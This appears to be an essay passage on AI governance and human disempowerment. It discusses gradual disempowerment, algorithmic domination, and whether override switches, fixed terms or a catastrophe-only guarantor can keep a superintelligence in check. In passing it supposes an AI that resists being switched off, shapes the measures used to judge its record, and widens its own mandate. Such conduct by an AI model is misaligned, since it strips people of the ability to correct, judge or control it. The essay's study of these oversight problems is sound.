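The simulation shows that an honest and obedient AI *could* narrow someone's choices, but not that real ones do. Mitelut and colleagues built in the feedback that produces the result, and the simulated person never gets bored with her favourite option. She also received more reward with the AI than without it, so the AI would have scored well on a test of her satisfaction. The AI never closed any of the four options, but she stopped using most of them.

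### When institutions no longer need people

People could lose control even if no AI changed what they wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that the economy, the state and culture have served people partly because they depended on people's participation. As AI systems replace workers, officials and artists, these institutions may depend less on people and serve their interests less well. For example, a state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to give its citizens a say than one funded by taxes on their wages. *Human empowerment in an AI society* summarises the paper's argument.

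This adds a kind of influence that the simulation leaves out. Suppose the town gets 80% of its revenue from residents' wages. If half of them threaten to leave, the mayor could lose up to 40% of the budget and has to listen. If the share falls to 4%, the same threat puts at most 2% of the budget at risk. The residents then have much less power over which futures are feasible, even though they still have their votes and nobody has changed their minds.

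David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, discussed the argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025. According to the interview's summary, people could lose control even if every AI did exactly as it was told. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) extends the worry to systems that people can switch off. David Manheim objected in a comment that "disempowerment" means losing control that people have now, and that the discussion had defined this control poorly. He has a point, since Ana never had much control over the economy. The claim is clearer if we ask what the residents can jointly change, and whether they could still change it in ten years.

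### An override that nobody can use

Ana might be subject to the system's power even if the system never misused it, just as she was subject to Marcus's. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies Pettit's idea of non-domination to the algorithms behind social media and online advertising. The companies that run these algorithms can shape what users see and think, and users have little power to hold the companies to account. Hamilton therefore thinks these users are already less free, whether or not a company interferes with any particular person.

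Hamilton also reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms could *reduce* domination, provided citizens have equal influence over whoever runs them. They argue that an algorithm has no will of its own, isn't affected by hunger or pride, and leaves officials less room to apply the law as they please. This makes sense for a program that decides on loans, but less sense for a superintelligence, because a system that pursues aims and adapts its plans to what people do is much more like Marcus than like a storm. If the superintelligence really has no will, we have to ask who can change its instructions.

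One obvious safeguard is to give residents a right to overrule the system or switch it off. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines whether this would be enough. He assumes a superintelligence that at least tries to do its job, has authority over a limited area, and needs people to renew that authority periodically. He then applies six requirements that we might make of any governing institution and finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions could fix two of these failures. The other two concern non-domination and citizens' ability to assess the government's reasons for what it does, and he thinks they call for new political theory.

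Rost requires that the people who hold an override have the abilities needed to use it. A central bank meets this standard fairly well. Most legislators couldn't run one, but with economists' help they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governors and replace them. These checks are partly independent, so one can work when another fails. Rost argues that similar checks on a superintelligence would tend to fail together because they all depend on people's ability to judge what it is doing.

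Safety depends heavily on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose each of three checks misses a serious abuse 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they all fail whenever people can't follow what the system is doing, and that happens 20% of the time, the three together are no better than one.

An override can be worth having even if people don't understand the system. The residents can switch it off because they dislike the results, just as a patient can dismiss a doctor without knowing any medicine. But the switch has to work even if the system would prefer that it didn't, and the residents have to be able to live without the system afterwards. If switching it off also stops the buses, the power and the food supply, they have a formal right that they can't safely use. Even a usable switch only lets them reject everything the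 system does at once, which gives them much less power than choosing what it does.

### Who can revise the feasible set

One way to divide power between the residents and the system is for the system to choose the town's constitution, make it impossible to change and then switch itself off for good. After that, nobody can dominate the residents through the system, any more than Marcus could once he had died. The residents can learn the rules and plan around them. But if the system made a mistake, nobody can correct it, and people born a century later will live under the same rules.

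Alternatively, the system's authority could lapse every ten years unless the residents renew it. Rost describes a Roman precedent in which the Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for no more than six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. A fixed term helps because the ruler's power ends even if no one catches the ruler abusing it. But the residents still have to decide whether to renew the system's authority, and Rost warns that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures they use to judge its record. Rome could also rely on its dictators to care about their reputations and fear the consequences of staying on, but a superintelligence might do neither.

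A third possibility is a guarantor that only blocks catastrophes, such as a deadly engineered plague, and leaves everything else to the residents. This can be more intrusive than it sounds, because how much it closes off depends on when the guarantor has to act. Suppose there are 1,000 possible histories and ten of them end in catastrophe. A guarantor that can wait until the last moment removes only those ten. If it has to act earlier, when it can't yet tell each of the ten apart from nine harmless histories, it removes 100, 90 of them harmless.

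| Arrangement | Who can change the feasible set later | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The system chooses once and switches itself off | Nobody | A permanent mistake |
| The residents regularly review its authority | The residents, if they can judge the system and live without it | Renewal becomes a formality |
| The system blocks only catastrophes | The system, within its mandate and perhaps beyond it | The mandate grows |

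The guarantor needs enough power to stop anyone in town from doing anything it counts as catastrophic. If nothing controls that power, the guarantor dominates the residents by Pettit's definition, even if it acts only once a century. Rost also expects constant pressure to widen the mandate of a system that does everything better than the institutions below it. A system that can prevent plagues could prevent car accidents too, and it may be hard to explain to an injured person why it didn't.

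Rost's own specification combines a limited mandate with regular review, which is more attractive than either alone. It still leaves a difficult choice about whether residents can vote to abolish the guarantor. If they can, the catastrophes it was blocking become feasible again. If they can't, part of the feasible set is permanently beyond their influence, and they have to live with whatever the guarantor's designers meant by "catastrophe".
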